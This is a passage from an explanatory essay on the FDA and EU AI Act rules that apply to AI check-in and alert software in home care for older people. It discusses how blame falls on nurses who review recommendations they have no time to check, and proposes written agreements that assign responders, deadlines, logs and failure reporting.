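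The third criterion depends on who receives the recommendation. The FDA counts anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care as a health care professional, including nurses and clinical social workers. A daughter, a neighbour or a police dispatcher does not qualify. The same advice, "ring her today about her breathing", could therefore be exempt when sent to a nurse but not when sent to a daughter.

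This distinction exists because Congress exempted some software from regulation on the understanding that a professional could examine the reasons for a recommendation and reject it. A patient or relative usually lacks the training to do that, so nobody qualified checks the recommendation before they act on it. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* confirms that the new guidance does not change the FDA's policies on software for patients and caregivers.

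A check-in that falls outside the exemption is not automatically a medical device. A daily call that only records whether someone answers has no diagnostic purpose, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software. But a system that tells the woman her tiredness is harmless, or that her weight gain needs treatment, comes much closer to diagnosing her.

The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives a clinician one recommendation instead of several options. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific recommendation failed the third criterion. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the change significant but "a bit confusing", because software that gives a specific directive fails under both versions. The FDA will ease enforcement for some of this software, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing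 in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and an exemption from FDA rules does not protect a vendor from a negligence claim.

The EU's AI Act will impose duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, which can include medical devices.

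Most simple check-ins would fall outside both groups. A telephone system that only counts missed calls may not meet the Act's definition of AI. The earlier date could apply to software that decides which callers get an ambulance first, helps a public authority decide who qualifies for home care, or infers emotions from someone's voice. A system that judges whether an older person sounds distressed could therefore be high-risk, while one that looks for distress only in the transcript might not be. The later date is more likely to matter for software that interprets readings taken at home to diagnose or treat illness.

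### Blame without the power to act

Vendors and buyers often present human review of the software's recommendations, known as a "human in the loop", as a safeguard. Critics object that the reviewer may simply take the blame. For example, a nurse could become responsible for hundreds of ratings she has no time to check, while the council saves money and the vendor sells its software as a mere aid to judgement.

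Under the FDA's fourth criterion, software can qualify for the exemption because its design lets a professional review the basis for its recommendations. If her employer doesn't give her time to do so, the software may remain exempt even though the review that justified the exemption doesn't take place.

Some evidence also suggests that blame falls on the person closest to the event. The TEC Services Association faulted an operator who had followed his script. In Southampton, the council investigated its adviser and then cited that investigation as a reason not to tell the family more, though this adviser had departed from the manual.

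The objection is weaker for compensation. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, and Lewis's son sued the two companies, not the operator. The greater danger for a nurse is discipline or the loss of her licence. She should still bear some responsibility, because she may be the only person who hears the woman struggling for breath, and she would have less reason to listen if she answered for nothing.

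Each party should instead be responsible for what it controls. The nurse should answer for how she used the time and information she had, her employer for how much of each it gave her, and the vendor for the errors it could have found by testing. If a nurse approves a wrong rating because she had no time to check it, an investigation should start with whoever set her workload. The AI Act moves in this direction by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

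### Writing down who does what

Responsibilities are much easier to settle before an emergency than after one. Buckett (2024), in *Anoush Summers*, found that the care company and the council had not clearly divided responsibility for reporting faulty wrist alarms. Nobody had trained the carers to test the alarms. The last carer to see Summers before her fall had not read the notes and did not know that her alarm was broken.

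In its reply, Supreme Care Services (2024) stressed that Summers had full mental capacity and could raise concerns herself. But by the company's own account, she was the one who told it that the alarm did not work, and being able to report a fault did not make her responsible for getting it repaired.

A written agreement should name a responder, set a deadline, provide cover at night, require a log and give people a way to report failures. For the woman's weight alerts, it might look like this:

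| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Responder | The duty nurse at her clinic, with a named deputy |
| Deadline | Ring within two hours, and send someone with a key if she does not answer two calls |
| Nights and weekends | An out-of-hours nurse who can reach a doctor |
| Log | When the alert arrived, who opened it, what they did and what they found |
| Reporting failures | One named manager, who replies within two working days |

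The responder should be a specific person or post, because when an alert is addressed to "the care team", each member can assume that someone else has dealt with it. The responder also needs a way into the home. Derrick Tully had a pendant alarm, but the council never installed a key safe, even though his family, carers and other professionals had repeatedly raised the problem. On the day he was found dead, carers had failed to reach him in the morning and again in the evening, and had no way into his flat.

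The deadline should apply to the whole response, because a rule that someone must open an alert within an hour achieves little if they can then leave it until Monday. Night cover is expensive, and a council may decide that it can't afford it. If so, it should tell the woman and her daughter the hours when nobody will read alerts, and give them a number to ring instead.

The people who need the log have to be able to read it. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary records show that before the fire that killed Caroline and Bernard Cleall, hospital and council staff had jointly assessed what telecare Caroline needed. The assessment was on an NHS system that the council's care managers could not open, so they could not see what staff had advised or whether she had declined a smoke detector, even though they were due to review her care within six weeks. A check-in service that keeps its calls in one system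 and the nurse's notes in another would have the same problem.

Anyone should be able to report a failure, including the woman, her daughter and a carer who notices that the scales have stopped working. The council and the vendor should also agree in advance what will happen if failures continue. Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest linking each kind of warning sign to a person who must act and a specific response, such as restricting the software or returning to an earlier version. They acknowledge that little evidence so far shows that such arrangements reduce harm to patients. A council could start collecting evidence by recording each month how many alerts missed their deadline and what happened to the people concerned.
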